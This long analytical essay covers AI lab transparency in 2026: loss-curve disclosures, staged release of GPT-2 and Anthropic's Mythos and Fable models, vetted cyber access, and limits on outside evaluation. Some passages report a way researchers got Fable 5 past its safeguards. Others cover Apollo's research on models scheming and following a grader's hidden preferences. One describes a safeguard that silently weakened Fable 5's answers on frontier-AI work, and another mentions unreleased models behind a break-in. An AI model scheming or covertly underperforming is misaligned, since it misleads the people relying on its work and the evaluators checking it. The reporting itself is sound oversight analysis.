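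According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that a lab can shift its loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push labs towards more RL, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, and their models might then improve abruptly once the limit rose.

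Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, since labs would move staff and chips from pretraining to RL.

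These are strong objections to relying on loss alone, though weaker ones to publishing it, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought loss was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This fits the metrics of internal development it proposed in September.

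### Did OpenAI's disclosure cause Anthropic's?

If one lab's disclosure reliably leads to another's, a lab that publishes gives up less than it seems to, because it soon learns about its rivals in return. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's, which came twelve days later, and Kaplan presented his curve as a response.

Anthropic had also guarded such information shortly before. On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic's research speed, with redactions that Anthropic justified by saying the information could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the removed material included Anthropic's loss figures. If Calvin is right, Anthropic decided within a month to publish numbers it had considered too useful to competitors, most likely because of OpenAI's post.

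Anthropic may also have published because of public pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and on 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures or explain why loss was a poor metric. Four days later Anthropic did both. Publishing its own loss figures also meant it could argue more credibly against a limit on loss. A lab that publishes to reciprocate would stop if its rivals stopped, but one that publishes to answer critics might continue. One exchange between two companies isn't enough to distinguish these motives.

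The exchange also carried less competitive risk than it appears to, because nobody can use it to tell which lab is ahead. Each lab measured its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at one might represent more or less skill than 0.80 at the other. oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable, and even those need care, because the same improvement can lower the loss more on one text than on another. Comparing each lab's recent slope with its own past is safer. According to Techkoll, METR thinks on that basis that Anthropic's loss has probably also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

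In the race models, the dangerous information is the size of the gap between the teams. These curves don't reveal that gap because their numbers don't mean the same thing at every lab, which would also make them useless for checking a common limit. The labs could make the numbers more comparable by testing all their models on the same new text and measuring loss per character instead of per token, though differences in training data would still affect the results. But they would then also know much more precisely who was ahead.

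An auditor could reduce that problem by running the test confidentially and announcing only whether each lab was below the limit. Rivals would learn little while all the labs were well below it, and more as they approached it. Anthropic has said instead that it will share data with OpenAI and others. If the companies do this privately, each will learn how close its rivals are. The public and governments won't get that information, which they might have used to slow the race.

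## What does staged release achieve?

Staged release means giving successively wider groups access to a model or finding. It gains time for a lab that thinks full publication is too dangerous and secrecy has too many drawbacks. How useful that time is depends on what people do with it and on how soon another developer releases a similar model without the same precautions.

### From internal use to open weights

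In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that AI software is a tool as well as a piece of information, so a developer can let people use it without giving them a copy. The developer must then restrict what people do with the model and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to remove the restrictions. Both are easier if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Misuse becomes harder to control as access opens, but restricting access concentrates power in the developer.

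In 2026 the leading labs also vary access according to who is asking, which gives roughly five stages.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the lab can learn or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | How the model behaves on long, real tasks, and whether it needs new safeguards |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the lab picks | What the model finds in real systems, which the partners can then repair |
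| Vetted users | People who prove their identity and purpose | Which safeguards get in the way of legitimate work |
| General access | Anyone, through the lab's servers | Ways around the safeguards that testers missed |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own hardware | What outsiders discover by studying or modifying the model, though the lab can no longer recall it |

Few models go through all five, and a lab can reverse any step except the last.

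An AI model can do harm during the first stage, while only its developer has it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticized many labs' safety policies for concentrating on testing before public release, an approach that suits products such as cars, which mainly endanger their customers. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that labs also often leave safeguards off the models they use internally. Holding a model back therefore prevents misuse by customers but not accidents inside the lab.

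### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news or automate abuse on social media, so it released the smallest version first and the largest nine months later.

| Month in 2019 | Model released (parameters) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post on GPT-2 |
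| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a detector |

Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied GPT-2, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Researchers at Cornell had GPT-2 continue a New York Times story, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. They found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real Times articles. A second study, which did not hand-pick the outputs, found that the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters mattered less than the step from 355 million to 774 million.

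Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. It quickly learned to reproduce each ideology, and an existing detector was much worse at spotting its output after fine-tuning. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions.

OpenAI kept considerable control over this research. Under its standard agreement, partners reported every four weeks and submitted manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, though only on safety grounds.

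Outsiders were also building copies. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish one but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs in August, three months before OpenAI released its largest model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far such efforts had got, so it didn't know how much extra time its delay provided.

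By November OpenAI had seen people discuss misuse online but had found no sign that they were acting on it. It admitted that it could not observe governments or skilled criminals. It concluded that the less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than it had thought, and released the full model.

Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. This is hard to prove, because a company that was sincerely worried could have made the same announcement. But the publicity did have a drawback, because the media attention led to online talk of misuse, according to Solaiman and colleagues. That talk had declined by mid-May.

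The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The Brown copy supports the second explanation, since a similar model had been freely available for three months without any large-scale misuse that OpenAI could find. The partners' work was still useful, because the Cornell results gave OpenAI evidence before the final release that the largest model would add little to the danger.

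### Claude Mythos Preview

The danger was easier to demonstrate in 2026. The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model from a data leak that Fortune (2026) reported in March. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old.

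Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because it first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model. Meanwhile, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

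Anthropic released the capability finding, the model and details of the flaws on separate schedules. It published the finding immediately, with a system card and a technical article on how the model worked, but gave only partners access to the model. It described some of the flaws that developers had already patched. For many others, it published cryptographic fingerprints and promised details once they were fixed. Attackers could learn from the announcement what such a model could do, although some of this was already public from the leak.

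### What defenders did with the time

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

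Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports without further checks because maintainers had asked it to. Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

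If people confirm the rest of the model's estimates at the same rate, there are nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Fixing them at the pace of the first six weeks would take over six years. The pace was likely to rise, since a typical patch took two weeks and many reports were new. Anthropic also thought its count missed some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. Companies that fix their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

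For most open-source software, then, defenders got a head start in finding flaws but not an equal one in fixing them. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

The head start that staged release gives defenders lasts until attackers get a similar model without safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. At that lag, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or November.

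### General release

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and gave partners Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a rival model, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, so they also caught harmless requests.

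Anthropic's position had changed quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that it still lacked strong enough safeguards. It had also recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to hurry. But it had been preparing for some time. In an outside bug bounty that ran for over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many tasks, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

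Soon after general access began, researchers at Amazon found something this testing had missed, a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. It trained a new classifier to block the method and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

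Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and said other public models could find them too. Whoever was right about the danger, Anthropic could withdraw and repair the model only because it ran on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had released the weights, people who had downloaded them could have ignored both the order and the new classifier.

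### Who gets protected first?

Anthropic decided largely by itself which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and that selective access lets the labs look responsible while charging for their strongest models. Once their credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice the later price of Mythos 5.

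Some of the choices are easy to defend. If Apple or Microsoft repairs its software, hundreds of millions of people benefit without using the model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

The criticism is more persuasive when applied to security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, and they compete with firms that did not have the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a further tie to Anthropic, because partners could buy access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. This does not show that Anthropic chose badly, but a company in its position has reasons to favor its business partners, and rejected applicants had nobody else to appeal to.

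*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Besides making the choice fairer, a board could reassure auditors that they would not lose access for publishing unflattering results. Anthropic itself wrote in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for such projects in the medium term. A board would need security experts and would have to keep secrets. Setting one up in the middle of an emergency could use up much of the head start, which is a reason to create it in advance.

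A board would not by itself solve the problem that so few have access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but Project Glasswing had only about 200 members in June. Many independent evaluators were left out, so they could not check Anthropic's claims about the model.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

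OpenAI opened its programme to applicants and varied the safeguards more than the model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), from 7 May, describes three levels:

- Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get a version that refuses less often, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches.
- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least often and requires stronger verification.

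In OpenAI's example, standard GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits a publicly known flaw, but the version for verified defenders writes it. The verified version refuses to run that code against a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the access levels differ mainly in what the model is allowed to do.

| | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
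|---|---|---|
| How organisations got in | Anthropic selected most of them | They applied and OpenAI vetted them |
| What everyone else had | Older, weaker models | The same general model, with more refusals |
| Main weakness | Few defenders benefited | Impostors or thieves might use a verified account |

OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, including small firms that no lab would think to invite. It depends on knowing who is using a model, so from June OpenAI required users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. Unlike OpenAI's approach, Anthropic's gave its partners a period when they had a much stronger tool than the public.

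Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's system. In September it again released a public model, Fable 5.1, and a restricted one, Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code in Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. This very narrow form of structured access should make misuse harder, though a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker who has obtained someone else's code.

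### Models that stay inside the lab

In November 2026, people inside the labs were debating whether to stop at the first stage. More than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling products built on them. Others wanted to stop training new ones.

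An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If OpenAI kept training at the same speed, slower releases would widen the gap between the models its staff use and those the public can see.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated that gap for Anthropic from a chart in METR's report on the company's research speed. He compared the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September and found an average difference of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 allowing for Fable 5's suspension. If this is the index on which thezvi equated 1.5 points with a month of progress, Anthropic's staff had models a little over three months ahead of those available to its customers.

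The best open-weight model trails the public frontier by about three months, as Raschka calculated, and Amazon's Ergo trails it by 177 days. Adding the gap between public and internal models puts the best open model roughly six months behind the models inside a leading lab. This estimate is crude because it combines two different measures and the figure for the internal gap comes from one company.

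Brinton wants labs to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. He argues that the gap between the models labs use internally and those they release is bad for transparency and needlessly intensifies the AI race. He says his rule would cost the labs little revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar proposal a week later in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require the lab to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days of that period, which he thinks would help the industry learn how to align its models. The Fable 5 episode gives his view some support, since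 within days a user exposed a weakness that extensive testing had missed.

A lab might release a model it should have withheld, because it could not otherwise use that model to build the next one. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills already feared that executives would put profit before safety. Amodei's waiting period slows the lab without giving it that incentive, but the public learns less from it.

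Either version of the rule would also have to define a public release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. If releasing Fable 5 counts as releasing the model, a lab could satisfy the rule with a heavily filtered version and let its staff use the unfiltered one. If it doesn't, Anthropic could not use Mythos 5 in its research until it let everyone use the model's hacking skills. The rule would also need an exception for safety testing, because a lab can't build safeguards for a model it isn't allowed to run.

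Publishing capability findings about internal models would achieve part of what Brinton wants at less risk. He could estimate the gap only because METR had published results for models that the public could not use. Publishing such results regularly would show how far ahead the labs are, but it would not give large numbers of users the chance to find a model's faults.

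## How much can outsiders check without the lab's help?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model that a lab sells, but little about how the lab made it or what else the lab has. Anyone with an account can run experiments on the product. Their findings depend on filters, terms of use and access rules, which the lab can change at any time.

### What a public model reveals

Outside testing works best for proving that a model can do something. If a tester gets a model to write a working attack, that proves it can, but a failure may only reflect the test set-up. Public tests therefore establish a minimum for what a model can do. A lab that calls a model safe is usually making a claim about the maximum, and checking that claim requires material that labs don't sell.

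| What the lab has | Why a tester would want it | How close an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | It shows abilities that refusals hide | Jailbreaks, which work unevenly |
| Earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) | They show behavior that came and went | Nowhere, unless the lab shares them |
| Internal tools | The same model may do more with better tools | Home-made substitutes |
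| Training data | It shows whether the model has seen the test questions | Indirect signs, such as a model that completes a question from memory |
| Failed training runs | They show whether a success was typical | Nowhere, unless staff talk |

Labs run some of their tests on versions of a model that outsiders can't use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company ran most of its tests for help with biological and chemical weapons on a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. An outsider who put the same questions to Fable 5 would mostly have measured those safeguards.

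Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues for access to checkpoints. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarizes Apollo's July 2026 argument that a tendency to scheme (pursue hidden aims) may peak partway through training and then become hidden before the final version, the only one everybody tests. That month Apollo also published results from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training. Apollo first taught each checkpoint that its grader and its developer had different preferences. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint followed the grader's preference 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time.

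A tester with only the late checkpoint would have seen the 87% but not the rise during training. The result doesn't confirm Apollo's main worry, that worse behavior might vanish before release, because this behavior was still plainly visible in the late checkpoint. That worry remains a prediction, which outsiders cannot test without checkpoints.

Holz began his August 2026 editorial in *Science* by claiming that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. That is true of his examples, tests of prerelease models and containment experiments, but not of every important finding. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, a public product, that was important enough for the US government to act on.

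### The Frontier Lag audit

Even where outsiders have access, they often test old models. *Frontier Lag*, which David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor first published in May 2026 and revised in September, measures how old those models are. They searched a large research catalogue for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 on language models and got 112,303 results. They then used an AI model to pick out, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

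One study compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the best model available to the public when the paper's researchers ran their tests. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Across the 12,668 papers that the study could score, the tested model trailed the best public one by a median of 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

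The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Fewer than a fifth of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the test date, so for the rest they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
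| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption: only the 746 scorable papers that gave a date | 3.52 |

The last figure doesn't rely on the guess, but researchers who are careful enough to give a date may also choose their models more carefully. It is safe to say that the typical paper tests a model behind the frontier, but how far behind is much less certain.

The findings on reporting are firmer. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated anywhere in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Roughly half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis may be unable to tell that the researchers tested a cheap model with its reasoning switched off. The audit found no good evidence that papers with negative conclusions tend to use weaker models.

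Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know whether better models would have changed any paper's conclusion, or why researchers chose the models they did. Cost, slow journals and poor access are all plausible reasons. Whatever its cause, the delay limits how well universities can check the labs' claims, because a lab may have replaced a model by the time an independent result appears.

Their easiest remedy to adopt is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist. A paper could cover its three core items in about two sentences by giving the exact model version, the level of capability its conclusions are meant to cover, and whether reasoning was turned on. They want journals to enforce the checklist. They also want funders to require this disclosure and pay for API access, since otherwise only well-funded groups with close ties to industry may be able to test the strongest models. The checklist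 was still a draft open for comment in the autumn of 2026, and the requests to funders were only a proposal. A repeat audit planned for 2028 should show whether the gap has changed.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

A researcher with a budget and the newest model can still get a misleading result, as testers found in June 2026. One paragraph in the 319-page system card for Fable 5 described a safeguard that worked differently from the others. If a request was about developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would answer less effectively without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

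Anthropic says in the system card that it introduced the safeguard because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without comparable protections, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore that rule. The safeguard covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, running training across many machines and designing AI chips. Anthropic said the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

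Even a safeguard that affects only 0.03% of traffic can distort an evaluation. A general test of 1,000 questions would include, on average, less than one affected question. But a test of how well a model can build a training pipeline might consist almost entirely of affected requests, and the tester would have recorded the weakened answers as genuine failures. The safeguard could thus have corrupted the measurement that people worried about automated AI research most want, without leaving any sign in the data.

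Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and quicker to build. From then on, flagged requests would visibly go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The system card's changelog records the new behavior under 11 June, a day before the whole model was suspended.

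Anthropic kept the restriction itself, though Willison would have preferred the company to drop it. An evaluator still couldn't measure Fable 5's skill at frontier development through the public product, but would at least know which answers to discard.

### Refusals and benchmark scores

Most of the difficulties evaluators reported had other causes, mainly Fable 5's filters for biology and cybersecurity. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how several organisations handled the filters. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its index and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8 retrying each refused question and one with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which fell from 75.14%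 to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.

Anthropic's own apps sometimes switched models in the middle of a task. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who didn't look there could credit one model with the other's work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. On tasks that filters diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, close to the 15.8% Opus 4.8 scored by itself.

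The Batch concluded that the safeguards had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, and that bypassing them wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would describe a model the public can't use. But anyone who wants to know what Anthropic's staff can do with the model, or what a thief could do with the weights, needs that result, and outsiders couldn't get it. They could get only the score with refusals, which is what a customer needs when deciding whether to pay for Fable 5.

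The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract-reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have let Anthropic keep its private questions. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it store their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. It had a plausible reason for this rule, since a company needs such records to investigate misuse.

### The British institute's missed test

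Government evaluators usually get better access than this, but they also need the lab's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute had regularly tested Anthropic's models before release. The June system card's contents list includes four sections on the institute's work, covering the model's hacking skills, the strength of its safeguards, its behavior, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

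Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September, reports tests by METR but has no such headings. They are missing because, as the Financial Times found, Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relates that this was the first time Anthropic had left out the British testers, and that it did give access to comparable American organisations.

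Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the closest thing to an explanation, a passage from Anthropic's launch post. Anthropic wrote that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the government had some say in the decision, but Anthropic did not say that the government had told it to leave the institute out.

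Later reports make pressure from Washington more likely. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Either American authorities had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed.

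Outsiders can't easily find out which, because the administration has not published its framework for AI security. Organisations from the left and the right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The reversal allows the labs to cooperate but doesn't require them to.

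The institute could still have tested Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but only with the same filters as everyone else. The loss matters partly because the institute is good at this work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart and called the episode a "worrying precedent". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory.

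### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Independent researchers have less standing than a government institute and take more risk when they test a model. Testing for dangerous behavior often means asking the model for things that the lab's terms forbid, so the lab may close the researcher's account and could in principle sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked labs for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which labs would not take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow sensible rules for disclosing what they find. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which labs would not suspend these researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that labs let independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, because a lab deciding alone may favour lenient critics. Hundreds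 of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes at each lab that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may concern. A shared centre makes sense because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

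Labs have gone furthest with programmes they run themselves, such as Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5, in which the lab decides what counts as a flaw. The nearest thing to a shared centre is perhaps the exchange between members of the Frontier Model Forum, but that is for companies. American law has not filled the gap. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and similar harms. It reasoned that what held researchers back was mostly the companies' control over their own platforms, which copyright law could not change.

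Fable 5 also exposed a limit of the original safe harbour idea, which stops a company from punishing researchers but doesn't stop an automatic filter from blocking their questions. Researchers would now also need accounts with the relevant filters turned off, which is closer to the vetted access that labs already offer to security professionals.

### Computing power and credits

Public computing programmes, such as the National AI Research Resource, mainly help researchers study open-weight models, which they can retrain and inspect without asking permission. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so some of what researchers learn probably applies to closed models too.

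API access to closed models costs money, and labs often give researchers free credits. AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage founded in January 2026, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research. This is a reasonable compromise for a young organisation, but it means part of AVERI's work depends on the companies it examines. *Frontier Lag* proposes grants for API use, which would remove this dependence and cost far less than a supercomputer.

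### The double-blind test of Gemini

AVERI has also tried out a solution to the ARC Prize Foundation's dilemma. On 27 August 2026 it and Google reported a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The method works roughly as follows:

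1. Each side submits the code it wants to run, and both must approve all of it.
2. Either side may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets. Software checks that those parts can call only approved functions, none of which can reach the network, so they cannot leak the other side's data.
3. The hardware certifies that the enclave is running the approved code and nothing else.
4. The encrypted questions and the encrypted model enter the enclave, and the model answers.
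5. The results go only to whoever the two sides agreed on beforehand.

The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions. The joint technical report puts the extra computing overhead below 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

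The pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. Some of Google's code was too complicated to convert, so AVERI accepted parts that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the hardware's certificate, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small, more than a year old, and fitted on a single GPU. Frontier models need many linked chips, and the method's developers name supporting them as their next milestone. Still, the pilot was a large step up from a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic and the British institute used only GPT-2 and five sample questions.

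AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and neither published a score. The public learned that the method works but nothing about how safe Gemini is. The enclave keeps the questions and weights secret, but who sees the results depends on the contract, so a future evaluator could make publication a condition of taking part.

With this arrangement, the ARC Prize Foundation could have tested Fable 5 without handing over its questions, and Epoch AI could have tested OpenAI's models on FrontierMath without giving the company the problems. It would not have helped the British institute in September, because a lab must still agree to put its model in the enclave.

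## What do evaluators inside a lab add, and who controls their reports?

A secure enclave lets outsiders test a model without seeing it. But testing a model can't show whether a lab's staff would notice a misbehaving AI agent, or how much faster AI has made their research. To answer such questions, an evaluator has to see how the lab works. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow this, in what researchers call embedded assessments. Evaluators have learned things they could not have learned from outside, but the labs have kept considerable control over how much of these findings others can read.

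### Employee-like access

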